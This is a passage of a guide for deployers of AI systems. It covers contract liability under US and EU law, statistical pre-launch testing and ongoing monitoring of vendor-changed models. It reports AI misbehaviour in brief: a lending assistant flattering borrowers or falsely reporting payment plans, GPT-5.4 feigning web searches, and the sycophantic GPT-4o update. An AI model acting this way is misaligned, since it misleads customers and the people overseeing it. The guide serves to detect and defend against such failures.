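Contribution is less useful to an American employer whose purchased model discriminates. Northwest Airlines owed compensation to female cabin attendants it had underpaid, and it sued the unions that had negotiated the pay to make them share the cost. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that Title VII gives employers no right to contribution. An employer that wants its vendor to pay part of a Title VII judgment therefore has to rely mainly on its contract, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about how far contracts can shift the cost of discrimination.

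In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), disability groups had sued Archstone, an apartment company, because many of its buildings were not accessible. Archstone settled, agreed to alter the buildings, and tried to recover all its losses on some of them from the architect, Niles Bolton. It conceded that its duty under the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act was non-delegable. The Fourth Circuit held that federal law blocked the indemnity, reasoning that an owner who could pass on the entire cost would have less reason to obey the law. The court also rejected Archstone's claims for breach of contract and professional negligence because they sought to recover the same losses.

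The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, allowed a narrower claim in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017). Disabled people had sued the city over an inaccessible bus terminal, and the city sued the companies that had designed and built it. Unlike Archstone, the city sought only losses caused by the contractors' own failings. The judges saw no conflict with federal disability law, and thought that blocking the claim would let contractors escape the consequences of their own mistakes.

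The Ninth Circuit's approach gives both sides a reason to be careful, and a deployer can write its contract to fit that approach by requiring the vendor to pay "to the extent that" the vendor's own acts caused the loss. If the vendor's training data caused 70% of a $2 million discrimination loss and the employer's failure to check the model's results caused the rest, the employer would claim $1.4 million. A clause that promised the full $2 million would be more likely to fail. However, neither case concerned Title VII, and judges in the Fourth Circuit might reject even the smaller claim.

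### Colorado's rule from January 2027

Colorado has written a similar distinction into a statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and loans. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it replaces a 2024 act and drops that act's duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments.

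In a state discrimination case about such a decision, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer. A contract term is void if it protects either of them from damages for its own acts or omissions. If a court finds a vendor 60% at fault for a $2 million loss and an employer 40%, an advance agreement by either to pay the other's share ($1.2 million for the vendor and $800,000 for the employer) would be void. The vendor can apparently still promise to pay its own share, as in *AECOM*, although the drafting is loose enough to argue otherwise.

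The division of fault may help an employer more than an indemnity would. If the rejected applicants recover the $1.2 million directly from the vendor, the vendor's liability cap does not bind them, because they never agreed to it. But the Colorado General Assembly made a developer liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the employer used it in another way and the developer had supplied the documents the act requires, the employer can validly promise to cover the developer's losses. Both companies can still buy insurance.

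The required documents cover several of the clauses a deployer would otherwise have to negotiate. The developer must describe:

- intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them
- known limitations and risks
- how to use and monitor the system and review its decisions.

The developer must also give notice of material updates within a reasonable time, which may be after the update. It does not have to supply test results. The state attorney general enforces these duties, and the act gives deployers no new right to sue over missing documents. A deployer should therefore include these duties in its contract with the developer.

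The duties fall mainly on application vendors. A developer owes the documents only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for important decisions, and a component supplier that does not know about that use is not a developer. An employer that builds its own CV screener on a general-purpose API may therefore receive no documents. The act also largely exempts healthcare providers covered by federal privacy law, except in employment decisions, so a hospital could not rely on the act to get documents about a triage model.

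### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on model developers. Since 2 August 2025, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to give documentation to firms that intend to build it into their own AI systems. The documentation must help those firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and covers matters such as intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, and the type and origin of the training data. The European Commission has had power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

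The required list does not include test results. Developers of the most powerful models must document their evaluations for the regulator, but not for their customers.

A hospital that buys a finished triage product is not building a system, so it depends on its vendor for information. The Act classes emergency triage, hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. The vendor of a high-risk system must provide instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks, human oversight and logs. It must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs from them. The deployer has duties of its own:

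- follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system and report serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

A deployer should keep its logs for longer than the six months the Act requires, because most injured people have much longer than that to sue.

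In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August of that year. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. A three-year contract signed now will run past the first date, so it should state who will do the extra work and who will pay for it.

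A deployer can also take on the vendor's duties unintentionally. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, so the Act treats the employer as the system's provider. The employer must then produce the risk assessment, technical documentation and instructions that a vendor would otherwise have supplied.

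## How to test a model through an API before deployment

Suppose an American lender wants to put an assistant built on a foundation model in front of its customers, who hold 200,000 conversations a month with the company. The assistant would answer questions about loans, set up payment plans, and decide applications for small loans. The lender can see only what goes into the model and what comes out, but it can still test the assistant before launch in seven steps:

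1. List the harms that its legal duties cover.
2. Set a tolerable rate for each harm.
3. Build test cases from real conversations.
4. Run the whole system on them, with its own instructions and tools.
5. Grade the results.
6. Decide whether to launch.
7. Record the reasons.

### Harms and tolerable rates

The list should start from the lender's duties, not the vendor's benchmark scores. For example, a borrower who has lost her job might write that she assumes she can skip this month's payment without penalty. If the assistant agrees to please her, she will owe a late fee and may damage her credit record. The assistant might also say it set up a payment plan when it did not, invent a reason for refusing a loan, or reveal one customer's details to another.

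The lender should define each harm precisely enough that two people would grade the same conversation the same way. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares narrow and broad definitions of failure. One of the tested models produced nonsense in 6.1% of answers and another produced almost none, so the comparison between them depends on whether nonsense counts as a failure.

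The law rarely sets a tolerable error rate. To choose one, the lender can start with how often its own staff make the same mistake, how much a customer would lose, and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. The lender will find a missing payment plan as soon as it compares the assistant's reports with its loan system, so it can accept more of those errors than of errors nobody would find. A tolerable rate helps the lender decide when to launch, but it does not make the remaining errors lawful.

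### The rule of three

If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A lender with 200,000 conversations a month could still have as many as 200 harmful ones. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the lender would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

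Small tests reveal little about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to pass every prompt as a model that fails half as often, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has the lower failure rate. The same benchmark is large enough to be informative about a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts.

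The lender can learn more from the same number of tests by testing for each harm only where it could occur. Suppose borrowers ask about missing a payment in 10,000 conversations a month. If the lender runs its 3,000 tests on conversations of that kind and finds no harm, the estimated upper limit is 0.1% of 10,000, or 10 borrowers a month instead of 200. The table applies this method to the whole list, using rates the lender might choose.

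| Harm | Conversations a month where it could occur | Most the lender will accept | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that a borrower can skip a payment | 10,000 | 10 a month (0.1%) | 3,000 |
| Reporting a payment plan that does not exist | 4,000 | 20 a month (0.5%) | 600 |
| Giving a false reason for refusing a loan | 5,000 | 10 a month (0.2%) | 1,500 |
| Revealing another customer's details | 200,000 | 2 a month (0.001%) | 300,000 |

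Testing is a poor way to keep the assistant from revealing another customer's details. The lender would do better to give the assistant access only to the records of the customer it is talking to.

### Cases from real conversations

The rule of three applies only to the kind of conversation the lender sampled. Suppose 2% of its customers write in Spanish and all the test cases are in English. If the assistant gives harmful answers in 5% of Spanish conversations, it will harm 200 people a month, and the English tests will not reveal any of them.

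Testing the model on a random sample of real conversations is the best protection against this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted the misbehaviour in those replies and compared it with the new model's behaviour after release.

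When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replaying real conversations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, cover only forbidden content such as sexual material. On those types of misbehaviour, replaying real conversations predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the test prompts. Replaying conversations did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

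A lender that has never used an assistant can start with transcripts from its human staff, although customers may write differently to a machine. It should remove names and account numbers, and set some conversations aside to test later fixes. A deployer without transcripts could start with public collections of chats. Williams and colleagues' predictions missed the real rates by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used a public collection, and by 1.75 when they used recent private data. But a general collection will contain few borrowers asking about missed payments.

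Rewriting each conversation many times to stretch a small sample provides less evidence than running the same number of independent tests, because similar cases tend to pass or fail together. If the lender has *n* tests in sets of *m* variants, they are equivalent to only about *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent tests, where *ρ* runs from 0 (variants' results are unrelated) to 1 (variants always give the same result). If the lender writes 30 variants of each of 100 conversations and *ρ* is 0.1, its 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 770 independent tests. The bound then rises from 0.1% to 0.39%, or from 10 misled borrowers a month to 39.

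Failures can also depend on a single detail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave models thousands of versions of the same school maths problems. In one problem, 82% of a model's mistakes came when one of the fractions was 2/7. A test of thirty variants without 2/7 would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

### Running the whole system

The lender should test the assistant that its customers will use, with the same model version, settings and instructions. The test should use copies of the assistant's software tools, because changing real payment plans during a test could harm borrowers.

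The bank Nubank does this for its card-support agent in Brazil. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that plays customers who react to what the agent writes. The simulator also answers the agent's requests to the bank's systems with invented but consistent results. Nubank sets its pass criterion in advance and runs the current and proposed agents through the same simulation. Only a version that meets the criterion goes on to a trial with real customers.

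Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent. Versions that did better in simulation generally did better in real use, although four versions is a small sample. Nubank uses the simulation to find large differences between versions and the live trial to find smaller ones. A lender could do the same, but a live trial exposes borrowers to any problems the simulation missed, and the lender owes them the same duties during the trial as after it.

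A test with unrealistic tools can give a badly wrong prediction. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because their test set-up differed from the live product. In later tests on coding agents, they gave the tool simulator past tool results and a copy of the code the agent had been working on. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

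They also note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The lender should therefore make its copy of the loan system time out in some tests and check whether the assistant reports that it could not set up the plan.

Replaying a real conversation is cheap, and the model is less likely to recognize it as a test, but a replay usually checks only one reply. Simulated customers can push back for several turns, which matters because some models give in only after a user insists. The lender can use replays for most of its tests and simulated customers to test for harms that build up over a conversation.

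### Grading the results

Staff can read 3,000 conversations, but larger tests need an automated grader, usually another language model with written instructions. A grader that misses failures makes a system look safer than it is. If a grader catches 80% of failures and finds none in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% ÷ 0.8 = 0.125%, rather than 0.1%. Across 200,000 conversations a month, that raises the upper bound from 200 harmful conversations to 250.

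A grader's overall accuracy is a misleading guide to how many failures it catches, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a grader that approves everything is 99.9% accurate and catches none of them. The lender needs to know the share of real failures that the grader catches, *s*, and the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags, *a*. If the grader flags a share *m* of all conversations, the true failure rate is (*m* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an equivalent formula.

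In the same 100,000 conversations, a grader that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations would flag 80 failures and 999 good conversations. People therefore have to check the flagged conversations before the lender counts them as failures.

To measure *s*, the lender can plant known failures among the tests and count how many the grader catches. Reading a random sample of approved conversations works badly when failures are rare. In this example the grader misses about one failure in every 5,000 conversations, so someone who read 300 approvals would have only a 6% chance of finding one. But if the grader catches 80 of 100 planted failures, its true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as 71%, which would raise the bound to 0.14%, or about 280 conversations a month.

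*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable when people have checked only a few cases, and depend on how representative those cases are. The planted failures should therefore resemble the assistant's own mistakes, because a grader that catches rude answers may still miss a warm, fluent one that tells a borrower what she hopes to hear.

The worst problem is a grader that shares the assistant's faults. If both tend to defer to confident customers, the grader will approve the answers it should catch, and running more tests will not help. The lender can reduce this risk by choosing a grader from another developer and giving it the loan terms and software logs, so that it can check the assistant's claims against them. Some of the planted failures should also involve customers who are confident and wrong.

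### Comparing groups

The assistant also decides loan applications, so the lender needs to compare its approval rates for different groups. The number of cases depends on the size of the gap the lender wants to detect. For two approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). If the assistant approves 30% of men and 24% of women, the lender needs about 855 applications from each group to detect the gap. To detect a gap half as large, 30% against 27%, it needs about 3,550 from each.

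A lender that tests only 200 applications from each group would miss the gap between 30% and 24% almost three times out of four. If a group makes up only 5% of applicants, the lender must collect about 17,100 applications to find 855 from that group. It may also have to estimate who belongs to which group, because Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking applicants about race or sex outside mortgage lending.

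The lender can get an answer from fewer cases by sending each application twice and changing only one detail, such as a first name that suggests a man or a woman. If 8% of pairs switch from approval to refusal and 2% switch the other way, about 216 pairs are enough to detect the difference. This test shows only whether the model reacts to the name. It would miss a model that marks applicants down for career breaks, which more women than men have taken, so the lender also needs the comparison of real applications.

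Approvals are easy to count, but a grader has to judge some differences in treatment, such as whether the assistant offers struggling borrowers of every age the same help. The grader may be less accurate for one group than for another, so people should check its grades for each group. A few dozen checks are not enough. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), people checked 48 cases for each of two test conditions, and after correction for the grader's errors, the difference between the conditions could still have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

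### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test case that passes once may fail if the lender repeats it, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single attempt, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts each.

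Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that no test has yet produced. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability *p* that each test case produces a harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of cases that score at least *ψ*.
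4. Extend the line to the number of conversations expected after launch.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 test cases, of which one in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest has a 1% chance. Extending a line through those two points gives a predicted chance of 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 conversations and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. The lender has probably not seen a failure, but it has reason to expect the assistant to fail fairly often for some customers.

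When Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their misuse tests, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. If a forecast is too low by a factor of ten, a company that expects 2 harmful conversations a month could get 20.

Forecasts can be less accurate on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method on toxic messages people had sent to a chatbot, and it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. One reason is that a rare kind of message may be missing from the test sample, and a line fitted to common messages cannot predict how the model will respond to it. Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to retrain the model to make its failures easier to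 forecast, which few API customers could do.

The method is also expensive if the API does not give token probabilities, because the lender has to estimate each *p* by submitting the same case many times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all.

Other methods look for failures where they are most likely. Kim and colleagues' method needs only prompts and answers. It starts with random versions of a question, learns which details tend to cause mistakes, and tests those more often. It then corrects for the uneven sampling, so if it tests a type of case ten times as often as random testing would, each failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision.

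A lender could try this method by varying the loan type, how many days late the payment is and the customer's tone. But the researchers tested it on maths problems with known answers, and left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to measure. The method needs some examples of failure to work.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but did so by altering the model's internal activity, which an API customer cannot do. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 200 runs and tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they measured excessively long answers to artificial prompts, and they warn against treating the results "as estimates of deployment prevalence".

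According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier methods, including Jones and colleagues', have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. The lender can use them to decide which kinds of conversation to test next, but they are too uncertain to replace the clean tests when it decides whether to launch.

### What the tests cost

Suppose a test conversation uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The input count is higher because the model processes its instructions and the earlier messages again at every turn. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the conversation costs 6 cents. Grading it with GPT-6 Sol, for which OpenAI charges the same rates, adds 1.7 cents if the grading uses 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

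The table also assumes that testers cost the lender $60 an hour and engineers $100, that checking a conversation takes five minutes, and that the grader wrongly flags 1% of conversations.

| Work | 3,000 tests | 300,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Running and grading the conversations | $230 | $23,100 |
| Checking the grader's flags | $150 | $15,000 |
| Planting 100 failures and having two people each mark 300 conversations (75 hours) | $4,500 | $4,500 |
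| Building the copy of the lender's systems (120 hours) | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $16,880 | $54,600 |

Running a hundred times as many tests costs only about three times as much, because most of the expense is in setup. A more expensive model would raise that multiple somewhat. With Claude Fable 5.2, which costs four times as much as Sonnet 5.5, the 300,000 conversations would cost $72,000 before grading. Batch processing, which suits replayed conversations that need only one reply, is half price on Anthropic's rate card. Having people grade all 300,000 conversations would cost $1.5 million.

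Many deployers can afford the API charges but have too few realistic cases to test. The lender's customers produce 300,000 conversations in six weeks. A clinic that receives 500 messages a month would need 50 years to collect that many. It cannot show from its own traffic that a fault is rarer than 1 in 100,000, so it has to limit what the assistant may do.

### The decision and the record

The lender should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. If one of the 3,000 missed-payment tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%, or 16 borrowers a month, more than the 10 the lender had decided to accept. It could then run more tests, correct the assistant's instructions, send these conversations to staff, or choose another model.

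After a correction, the lender needs new test cases, because repeating the old ones would show only that the assistant now handles those cases. It must also count every attempt. An assistant that misleads 0.1% of borrowers has a 5% chance of passing a batch of 3,000 tests, but if the lender runs ten new batches without fixing the problem, the chance that the assistant passes at least one is 40%.

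A useful record would let an outsider repeat the test and follow the decision. It should include:

- the list of harms, the tolerable rates and the reasons for them
- where the cases came from and which customers they left out
- the model version, instructions, settings and dates
- every output, including those from failed rounds
- the grader's instructions and the share of planted failures it caught
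- what the lender changed, who approved the launch and who objected.

Someone who did not build the assistant should review all this, as SR 26-2 recommends for conventional models. If a borrower accused the lender of carelessness, a dated record of its tests would put it in a much stronger position than the hospital in *Fletcher*, which had only a questionnaire. The record could also hurt the lender, because it would show that managers expected up to 10 misled borrowers a month and launched anyway. They would need to explain why that was reasonable, for instance by showing that their staff had been making the same mistake more often.

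Testing is not a defence when liability does not depend on the deployer's fault. Even 300,000 tests without a failure would not protect a hospital that breached a non-delegable duty through its vendor's carelessness, or excuse the lender for a deceptive statement or an unjustified disparity in its approvals. Test records may still reduce what a deployer pays. When a court divides damages between a hospital and its vendor according to their responsibility, the hospital can use its tests to argue for a smaller share.

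## How to monitor a model that the vendor can change

The lender's launch tests cover one model, with one set of instructions, talking to one group of customers. All of these can change within weeks. The vendor may update the model, retire it or send some requests to a different one. The lender's staff may rewrite the assistant's instructions or connect it to a new tool. Customers' needs may also change. If a large local employer closes, three times as many borrowers may ask about missing a payment. The assistant would then mislead 30 borrowers a month instead of the 10 the lender had accepted, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

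The lender can repeat its tests before it changes its own instructions or tools, but not before a vendor change that it does not know about.

### Version pinning and retirement

Pinning means asking the API for a fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that the developer can point at a newer model. It lets the lender test planned upgrades before they reach customers, but only until the developer retires the pinned version.

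OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. Preview models may get only two weeks. In practice, the notice can be shorter than six months. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days, which is what customers of Claude Opus 4.5 received in November 2026. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they sell, so their customers have to check which timetable applies.

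Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 that date is 28 September 2027, so a lender that launches with it in January 2027 can count on about nine months. The lender should budget for a full round of tests every year. It should also keep its test cases on its own systems, because vendors can withdraw testing tools too. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its hosted evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026.

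Pinning fixes the model's name, but the vendor can still change the software around it. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error in August 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour. In spring 2026 Anthropic traced a wave of complaints to three changes in its coding product, Claude Code. The changes, one of which lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, also affected Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Deployers that used the toolkit could therefore have received worse answers from the same model, though those that called it directly through the API were unaffected. Deployers can avoid some changes of this kind by choosing settings such as the amount of reasoning themselves.

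### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

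OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but managers chose to rely on the favourable numbers and released the update. The users' approval was weak evidence, because people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

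Users and OpenAI noticed the problem within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users complained about the tone. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

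A clinic whose receptionists drafted replies in ChatGPT would have received the new version without warning. A company that had pinned a dated version through the API should have kept the old one. A deployer that hadn't pinned a version could still have caught the change with a small daily test, provided the test covered flattery.

For example, the lender could send the assistant 100 new missed-payment cases every day and investigate if two or more fail. If 0.1% normally fail, this would cause fewer than two false alarms a year on average. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, the test would have a 96% chance of catching it on the first day, or 91% if the grader misses a fifth of failures. At the prices in the previous section, running and grading these cases would cost $7.70 a day.

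### Detecting a changed model from its answers

A deployer can also test whether the model has changed at all. Asking the model its name doesn't work, because models can rarely identify their exact version and a provider can instruct them to give another name, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because the same model can word its answers differently on different hardware.

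Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. The tester sends the same 25 or so prompts to the API and to a trusted reference, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

*D* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*B*,

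where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the average matches within each collection and *B* is the average between them. If answers match in 12 positions within each collection but only 9 between them, *D* is 6. The program shuffles the answers between the two collections many times to see how often chance produces a value that high. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model.

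Gao and colleagues applied the method to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published models. The lender has no copy of a closed model, but it can compare the model's current answers with those it saved on launch day.

The test is weaker if a provider switches only some requests to another model, as Cai and colleagues also found. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries a tester then needs as ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*), where *ε* is the share of requests that go to the other model, *q* is the chance that one of its answers is recognisable as coming from it, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of missing the switch. If 10% of requests go to the other model and 30% of its answers are recognisable, a lender that accepts a 5% chance of a miss needs about 100 queries. The formula assumes that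 the right model's answers never look suspicious, so a real test needs more queries.

*API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect partial switching. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. The calculation requires the advertised model's weights, so the method works only for open models.

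Three other methods need only one word or token from each answer. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asks many times for a random number, colour or animal, because the most common answers differ between models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which two first words are almost equally likely, since even a slight change to the model can make one of them much more likely than the other. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracks the probabilities that some APIs report for the first token.

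| Method | What the tester needs | Queries and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching whole answers (Gao and colleagues) | Saved answers or a trusted copy | About 250 answers, under $1 | Median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model |
| Counting surprising answers (*API-TAIL*) | The model's weights | 200 answers, under $0.16 plus computing | At least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% switch in 13 of 16 settings |
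| Favourite words (Bruckner) | A trusted copy, with reasoning switched off | About 120 one-word answers | 10.6% false alarms and 10.6% misses |
| Near-ties (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | The lowest randomness setting and a visible first word | About $2 a year for hourly checks | Changes on 8 of 53 services in 23 days |
| Token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | An API that reports probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 37 suspected changes on 189 services in over four months |

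The cheapest methods are often unavailable for the models that deployers use most. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach in 2025 reported probabilities. The near-tie method needs a setting that controls randomness, which Anthropic's newer models no longer accept, and neither that method nor Bruckner's works when a model's reasoning is hidden. For a model like Claude Sonnet 5.5, the lender would have to rely mainly on matching whole answers and repeating its own tests for harm.

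The risk also depends on who runs the model. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models and none affected the 19 OpenAI services in the study. One change in the later study was confirmed by the hosting company, Together AI, which had announced that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The risk may be higher with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinguishable from the official service's. Deployers that buy through an application vendor therefore have more reason to run these tests than those that buy directly from the developer.

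None of the methods shows whether a change is harmful, and repeated checks produce false alarms. At an error rate of 10.6%, a weekly check of an unchanged model would produce five or six a year. The lender should treat an alarm as a reason to repeat its tests for harm, and use the weekly review to catch problems that those tests miss.

### The weekly alarm

Each week the lender's reviewers read 1,000 conversations, chosen at random from about 46,000. They count every mistake they would correct, most of them minor, and normally find one in 0.5% of conversations. They therefore expect five failures a week, but chance will produce more in some weeks. If the expected number is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* failures is approximately

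e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!.

The lender investigates if the count reaches 11. With *λ* = 5, the formula's results for 11 and above add up to about 1.4%, which means a false alarm about once every 17 months. If the failure rate rises to 1.5%, *λ* becomes 15 and the count has about an 88% chance of reaching 11 in the first week. The table compares this threshold with two others.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Chance of catching a rise to 1% in the first week | Chance of catching a rise to 1.5% in the first week |
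|---|---|---|---|
| 9 failures | 6.8% of weeks | 67% | 96% |
| 11 failures | 1.4% of weeks | 42% | 88% |
| 13 failures | 0.2% of weeks | 21% | 73% |

A false alarm takes the lender a few days to investigate, while each week at a 1.5% failure rate adds about 460 faulty conversations. A lender with staff to spare might therefore prefer the lower threshold. The lender can also add up the failures from the last four weeks and investigate if there are 31 or more in 4,000 conversations. If the failure rate rises to 1% and stays there for four weeks, this check detects the rise about 94% of the time.

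The same sample would rarely catch a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Reviewers would expect to see it once in 100 weeks, although it would affect about two customers a month. If it became ten times as common, it would affect about 20 customers a month but appear in the sample only one week in ten. Even then, one extra failure would rarely bring that week's count to 11.

To catch rare faults, the lender needs to check every conversation. A program can compare each payment plan the assistant reports with the loan system, and search each reply for someone else's account number. Neither check requires a person or another model to judge the answer.

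### What graders and reviewers miss

An automated grader can screen all 200,000 conversations a month for about $3,400. If it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, the rates used for the launch tests, it will flag about 2,800 conversations when the failure rate is 0.5%. Reviewers would need about 230 hours to check them, but the flagged conversations would probably include one or two of the month's rare failures, those that occur once in 100,000 conversations.

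The grader is also a model that its vendor can change, so the lender should have it regrade a fixed set of conversations every week and check whether any verdicts change. The lender still needs the random sample to find failures that the grader approved.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and they tend to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for objects missed 7% of the objects that appeared in half the images, but 30% of those that appeared in 1%. Reading conversations is a different task, but the lender's failures are even rarer.

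If the lender's reviewers also missed 30% of failures, a true rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1.5% would look like a rise from 0.35% to 1.05%. An alarm set at 11 failures would then have only a 48% chance of catching the rise in the first week. The lender can measure the reviewers' miss rate by planting failures, as it does for its grader. If the miss rate is 30%, lowering the alarm to 9 would raise the chance of catching the rise in the first week to 72%, with false alarms in about 1% of weeks.

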